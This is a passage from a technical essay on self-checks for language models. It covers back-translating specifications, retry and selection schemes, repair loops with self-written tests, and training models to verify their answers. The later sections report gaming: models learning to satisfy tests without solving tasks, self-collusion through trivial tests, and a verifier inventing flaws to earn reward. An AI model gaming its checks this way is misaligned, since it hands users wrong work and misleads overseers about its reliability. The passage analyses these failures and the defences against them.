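A reader who compares a specification directly with the request may see what they expect to find, because they have just read the request. In Amster and colleagues' method, one model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request. A second model then compares this translation with the request without seeing the specification.

The test used 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements, some of which did not match. The baseline was a single model that saw both the request and the formal statement, along with the same advice about which differences matter. The table shows the error rates for Lean and Dafny, inferred from the published results, and how much a pass multiplies the odds that a statement is faithful.

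| Method | False acceptance | False rejection | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, single model | 4% | 30% | 17 |
| Lean, back-translation | 12% | 13% | 8 |
| Dafny, single model | 8% | 15% | 11 |
| Dafny, back-translation | 6% | 8% | 17 |

Back-translation was more accurate on average in both Lean and Dafny, and Amster and colleagues report the same for two other proof assistants. In Lean, the gain came from rejecting fewer faithful statements, and a pass became weaker evidence that a statement was faithful. In Dafny, back-translation reduced both false rejections and false acceptances.

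The translator should not see the request. When Amster and colleagues showed it the request, the method caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful statements. A capable judge may not need the translation. In a variant where the judge also saw the specification, the method greatly helped weaker judges, but Gemini 3.7 Flash did about as well in a single step as with the method.

Most of the mismatches in this experiment were planted, such as a changed number or a negated statement. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Mathesis*, which used Lean statements written by models and labelled by people. Back-translation did worse there, with an F1 score of 0.65 against 0.85 for direct comparison. That study used an older model, but the mistakes in its Lean statements were closer to those a self-check has to catch.

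An accurate translation of the faulty circle specification would be "returns the circle passing through all three points". A judge that understood the request would see that this isn't necessarily the smallest circle, but one that shared the author's misconception would conclude that the two descriptions match.

### Asking the user

The user may be the only one who can settle an unclear request. Most users can't read a formal specification, but they can often judge an example. Amster and colleagues mention two tools, nl2spec and ARTEMIS, for temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. With these tools, the user accepts or rejects translations of parts of a requirement or example sequences of events that distinguish possible meanings.

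A model could do something similar for the circle by writing two specifications and finding an input on which they differ. It could then draw the flat triangle with both circles and ask which one the user wants. An acute triangle wouldn't help, because both specifications give the same circle. The model could also base questions on the alternative programs that Silva and colleagues use to expose weak specifications. For the ladder, it could ask whether the answer should be 462 or 0.

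This approach works only if the model considers more than one interpretation. Suppose it interprets the request ten times in fresh contexts and confuses the circles 95% of the time. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be right and prompt a question. If the model always confuses the circles, comparing its interpretations will never reveal the ambiguity.

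The model can avoid this problem by showing the user a few worked examples even when its interpretations agree. The examples need to include unusual cases, such as a very flat triangle, because the user would see nothing wrong with the circle around an acute triangle.

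## Selecting, repairing and training with self-checks

Scripts often act on the verdict of a self-check. They may discard a failed answer and ask for another, pick one of many samples, or send a failed program back to the model for repair. During training, the verdict can also determine which outputs the model learns to produce more often. All of these uses change what reaches the user, so a false acceptance rate that is tolerable when a check only reports its verdict can do much more harm.

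### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a model solves a hard task in 1% of its attempts, and its check passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones pass. If a script retries until an answer passes, that answer has about a 17% chance of being right (100 out of 595).

Limiting the script to one attempt doesn't make a passed answer more reliable. But the check then rejects 94% of the answers, so the user gets a wrong answer on 5% of such tasks, compared with 83% when retries are unlimited.

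The table gives the probability that the returned answer is right, again assuming that right answers always pass.

| False acceptance rate | Model right 1% of the time | Right 10% | Right 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 31% | 80% |
| 5% | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

On the hardest task, the returned answer is right at least half the time only if the false acceptance rate is about as low as the model's success rate, or lower. The attempts also have to be independent. If the model always makes the same mistake and the check always accepts it, the script returns that mistake on the first attempt.

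A real workload mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on 900 tasks and 1% of the time on another 100, with the same 5% check.

| Attempts allowed | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 811 | 9 | 180 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 897 | 19 | 84 | 97.9% |
| 10 | 903 | 43 | 54 | 95.4% |
| No limit | 912 | 88 | 0 | 91.2% |

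The first few retries mostly correct slips on easy tasks. After that, nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, and most of the answers that pass the check are wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real code. They used the original tests of two Python benchmarks as the check, and much larger sets of tests to decide which programs were correct. The share of wrong programs among those returned rose with the number of attempts. Weaker models also produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests, so some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried.

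The best limit on attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, returning an answer that passed the tests is worthwhile only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. At that ratio, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing were free. People wrote the tests, so the experiment doesn't show how tests written by the models themselves would compare. A proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof avoids the problem, because retrying can then only replace a missing proof with a valid one.

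### Choosing among samples

Instead of stopping at the first pass, a script can collect many programs and choose one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, introduced an influential way to do this with tests that the same model writes. The model writes, say, 100 programs and a large set of tests, and a script runs every program on every test. It puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into a group, and scores each group by

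number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

The script then returns any program from the group with the highest score. In one example, two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 6, while a third passes four tests but scores only 4 because no other program passes the same four.

With the strongest model in the experiment, CodeT raised the share of HumanEval problems solved from 47.0% to 65.8%. At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 92.1% of the problems, so the selection still failed on many problems that had a correct program available. The gain was much smaller on the hard problems in the contest benchmark CodeContests, where the share solved rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. The selection used no ground truth. The researchers removed the worked examples from the problem descriptions and used the benchmarks' own tests only to score the result.

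The method relies on wrong programs rarely agreeing with each other. Slips produce many small groups of wrong programs, so the right group can win even if most programs are wrong. But if many programs share a misunderstanding, they agree with each other and can outscore the right group. Suppose the model confuses the two circles in 60 of 100 programs and in 6 of 10 tests on obtuse triangles. The wrong group then scores 60 × 6 = 360 and the right one 40 × 4 = 160.

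Newer methods change how the programs are compared or who writes the tests. *SkyCoder*, a baseline in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026), needs no expected results. It runs each pair of programs on generated inputs, gives both a point whenever their outputs match, and returns the program with the most points. This avoids errors from wrong expected results, but a program based on the most common misunderstanding can still get the most points. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) groups programs by symbolic analysis and reports that writing tests was the main overhead of running CodeT. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses CodeT's idea by using agreement with sampled programs to discard invalid tests.

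Others train the model to write better tests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, pool the tests that a model writes and choose the program that passes the most. They also prove when this works. Let *s* be the probability that a test rejects a correct program. Let *d* be the probability that a test accepts the correct program and rejects a given wrong one, taking the wrong program that is hardest to catch. With *N* programs, at least one of them correct, and *K* independent tests,

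P(choosing a wrong program) ≤ (*N* − 1) *e*^(−*K*(*d* − *s*)²/2)

provided that *d* is greater than *s*. Each test extends the correct program's average lead over a wrong one by at least *d* − *s*, so with enough tests the lead outgrows chance variation. With 16 programs and a difference of 0.3, the bound guarantees an error below 5% after 127 tests.

If the tests contain the same mistake as the programs, adding more tests makes things worse. Suppose half the tests use obtuse triangles, and 95% of those list the radius of the wrong circle as the correct answer. Out of 200 tests, a correct function passes about 105 and the faulty one about 195.

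Before any special training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.6% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. Using the model's own tests to choose among 32 programs raised the score to 43.0%. Using only the few public examples that came with each problem raised it to 46.0%, and adding the model's own tests to those examples brought it only to 46.2%.

### Repairing a program

In a repair loop, the model rewrites a program that fails the check, so a false rejection can turn a correct program into an incorrect one.

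Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models write a program and ten tests for each problem, then repair the program in up to two rounds. They distinguish two kinds of feedback. Post-execution feedback comes from comparing the program's output with the test's expected result. It can be a bare verdict or include the input, the expected result and the actual output. In-execution feedback is a trace of the program's variable values as it runs on a test input. The model receives neither the expected result nor a verdict, and has to judge from the trace whether the program is right.

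The table gives the share of HumanEval+ problems solved before repair and after two rounds. The trusted tests came from the benchmark, and both test columns use detailed feedback.

| Model | Before repair | Trusted tests | Self-written tests | Trace only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
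| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

All four models improved when given trusted tests, which shows they could use good feedback, but they got worse when given tests they had written themselves. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected results on HumanEval were right, but only 59% of its sets of ten had no errors, and a single error was enough to fail a correct program.

On LiveCodeBench the effect depended on difficulty. These are GPT-4o's results, as shares of all problems at each level.

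| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right programs that failed the model's tests | 56.6% | 28.0% | 6.0% |
| Wrong programs that failed the model's tests | 8.8% | 64.6% | 91.4% |
| Solved before repair | 89.3% | 33.1% | 6.0% |
| Solved after one repair, verdict only | 89.9% | 41.1% | 6.0% |
| Solved after one repair, with details | 85.5% | 36.0% | 8.6% |

Repair raises accuracy only if it fixes more programs than it breaks. Among the programs that failed the self-check on easy problems, right ones outnumbered wrong ones by more than six to one, so GPT-4o had to fix wrong programs at over six times the rate it broke right ones to keep accuracy the same. On medium problems, it could break right programs at twice the rate it fixed wrong ones without lowering accuracy. On easy problems, showing the model the details of the failure did more harm than showing it only the verdict, probably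 because a wrong expected result gives it a specific wrong target.

On the hard problems, none of GPT-4o's correct programs passed all ten of its own tests. The only programs that passed all ten were incorrect, and this happened on 2.6% of the problems.

Using traces keeps wrong expected results out of the feedback, but the gains were small, between 0.5 and 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench after two rounds. Suppose a correct circle function returns 5 for the flat triangle and a self-written test expects 13. Post-execution feedback would push the model to break the function, while a trace would not contain the 13. But if the function is faulty and the model has confused the circles, a trace ending in 13 will look correct to the model.

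With self-written tests or traces, the interpreter provides facts about what the program did, but nothing in the loop provides ground truth about the task. The four models date from 2024, and a model that writes correct tests more reliably would reject fewer correct programs.

### Rewarding a model for checking its answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by sampling outputs, scoring them, and making higher-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually reward correct answers, but they can also reward the model for correctly judging its own answers.

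Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared two ways of training models on mathematics problems. They trained one copy of each model only to solve problems. The other copy also wrote solutions, but earned a reward only for correctly judging whether a solution was right. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that marked every solution right would earn only half the possible reward. Ground truth came from reference answers, which a script used to label every solution.

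The middle columns give average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The last three show how often each model correctly judged solutions by a different model.

| Model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to verify | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
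| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to verify answers could solve problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and their answers were shorter, about a quarter as long for the 7B model. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the smallest and largest models their best average scores, 22.7% and 40.3%.

The paper's other main claim is that training a model to solve problems doesn't make it better at checking. This fits the results for the two smaller models, but solving practice improved the 7B model's judgement almost as much as verification practice did. The study covers only three small models and one subject, so we can't tell whether the asymmetry would disappear in larger models. Overall accuracy doesn't show how much of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong solutions.

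### Training code writers and test writers together

A test has to pass correct programs and fail incorrect ones, and training has to reward both. A model rewarded whenever correct programs pass its test can write trivial tests that every program passes, and one rewarded whenever programs fail can write tests with wrong expected results.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, derive a reward from the way the tests will choose between programs. A valid test separates a right program from a wrong one if the wrong one fails it. An invalid test favours the wrong program if that program happens to pass. A test's average contribution to choosing the right program is therefore

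(share of valid tests) × P(wrong program fails a valid test) − (share of invalid tests) × P(wrong program passes an invalid test)

The method, *CURE*, trains one model to write both programs and tests, and rewards each test according to an estimate of this quantity. It needs trusted tests from the dataset to decide which of the model's programs count as correct, but it doesn't need reference programs.

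The choice of reward changed the false acceptance rate. When the model earned a reward for any test that all correct programs passed, wrong programs passed 42.2% of its valid tests and 14.7% of its invalid ones. With the derived reward, these figures were 36.5% and 9.1%. Training the model only to write programs did not make its tests more accurate.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues also train one model to write both programs and tests, but in two stages. In the first stage, a test earns a reward if its expected result matches the output of a reference solution. In the second, it must also make one of the model's own recent wrong programs fail. A small model that started with the second stage received almost no rewards to learn from. On TACO, the benchmark that also supplied the training problems, choosing programs by self-written tests raised the 7B model's accuracy by 4.3 points before training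 and 11.3 points after both stages. On LiveCodeBench, the gain fell from 14.5 points to 11.8, although the trained model was already more accurate without this selection and had less room to improve.

A model rewarded for writing both programs and their tests has an incentive to write trivial tests that its programs will pass. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this self-collusion in *Code-A1*. To avoid it, they train two separate models, rewarding a coder for passing tests and a tester for exposing faults. They use a reference solution to remove unusable tests and correct wrong expected results.

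In this set-up, letting the tester read the code helped, and the smallest coder's score on HumanEval+ fell from 72.7% to 68.7% without it. Konstantinou and colleagues had found the opposite when models supplied their own expected results. When a reference solution supplies the results, the tester can use the code to find inputs that expose faults without copying the code's mistakes. In one case, the tester learned to use lists with many repeated numbers, which exposed a fault that the benchmark's human-written tests had missed.

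The evidence that separate models work better than one is weaker. Averaged over three benchmarks, the largest coder scored 70.7%, while a single model that wrote both the code and the tests, without seeing the code when it wrote the tests, scored 70.4%.

### Proofs that a model grades itself

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language can't be checked by running tests. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians' scores for a sample of proofs served as ground truth.

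The verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws. The researchers therefore used experts' ratings of the verifier's reports to train another model to check whether the reported flaws existed. When they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the reports, as judged by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

They then trained a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The reward for a response in the right format is

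0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (quality of the self-assessment)

A worthless proof earns 0 if the model rates it perfect, and 0.24 if the model accurately rates it worthless and argues the rating well. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote and revised many proofs until one passed all 64 of the model's own reviews or the model reached a limit. Experts graded the best proofs and found that the model had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Shao and colleagues report that the model usually identified the real flaws in the proofs that were not fully correct.

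### Optimising against a check

Training a model against a fixed check should raise the check's false acceptance rate. Wrong outputs that pass get the same reward as right ones, so training removes the errors that the check catches and leaves those it misses. Models sometimes also learn to satisfy tests without solving the task.

A pass can become more reliable even when the false acceptance rate rises. Of the earlier 1,000 outputs, 800 are right and always pass, 160 contain slips that pass 5% of the time, and 40 contain misunderstandings that pass 95% of the time. If training turns 90% of the outputs with slips into right ones, the false acceptance rate rises from 23% to 69%, because most of the remaining errors are misunderstandings. But the share of passing outputs that are right also rises, from 94.6% to 96.1%.

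The result is worse if training turns caught errors into uncaught ones. Suppose that half of the 154 outputs that failed become right, and the other half stay wrong but now pass. Accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, but every output now passes, so only 88% of passing outputs are right.

The danger may be greatest when the check is whether the model's outputs agree with each other. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) warns that training on such agreement can reinforce a wrong consensus and spread the error to other problems. If 60% of a model's programs compute the same wrong circle, rewarding the majority would make that mistake more common.

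One experiment suggests that a good fixed check can withstand some optimisation. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 150 steps using tests from a trained 4-billion-parameter model, which they kept fixed. Accuracy improved about as much as with trusted tests. But the experiment was short, and the tester was a different model from the one being trained. They also compared accuracy, not how many wrong programs had started passing the tests.

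The main reply to the argument is that the check need not stay fixed. Xu, Zhang and colleagues train their tester on wrong programs from the model's most recent attempts, so the training covers current errors. Shao and colleagues retrain their verifier on new proofs as the proof writer improves. The expert grades are good evidence that this can work, because the model had searched hard for proofs that would pass its own reviews, and most of the best ones were correct.

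A self-check can learn only from errors that are labelled as errors in its training data. In the last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2's training, models supplied all the labels for new proofs. The verifier reviewed each proof several times, and the proof was labelled correct if no review found a flaw that was then confirmed. The researchers report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but if every review missed a flaw, the verifier would have been trained to accept the flawed proof.

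Reference answers avoid that mistake, but they help only if training uses them on the errors that matter. Chen, Wang and colleagues discarded every problem on which all the model's sampled answers were wrong, because such problems are usually too hard to learn from. If a model confused the two circles in every sample, the reference answer would show that all the samples were wrong, and the problem would be dropped from the verification training.
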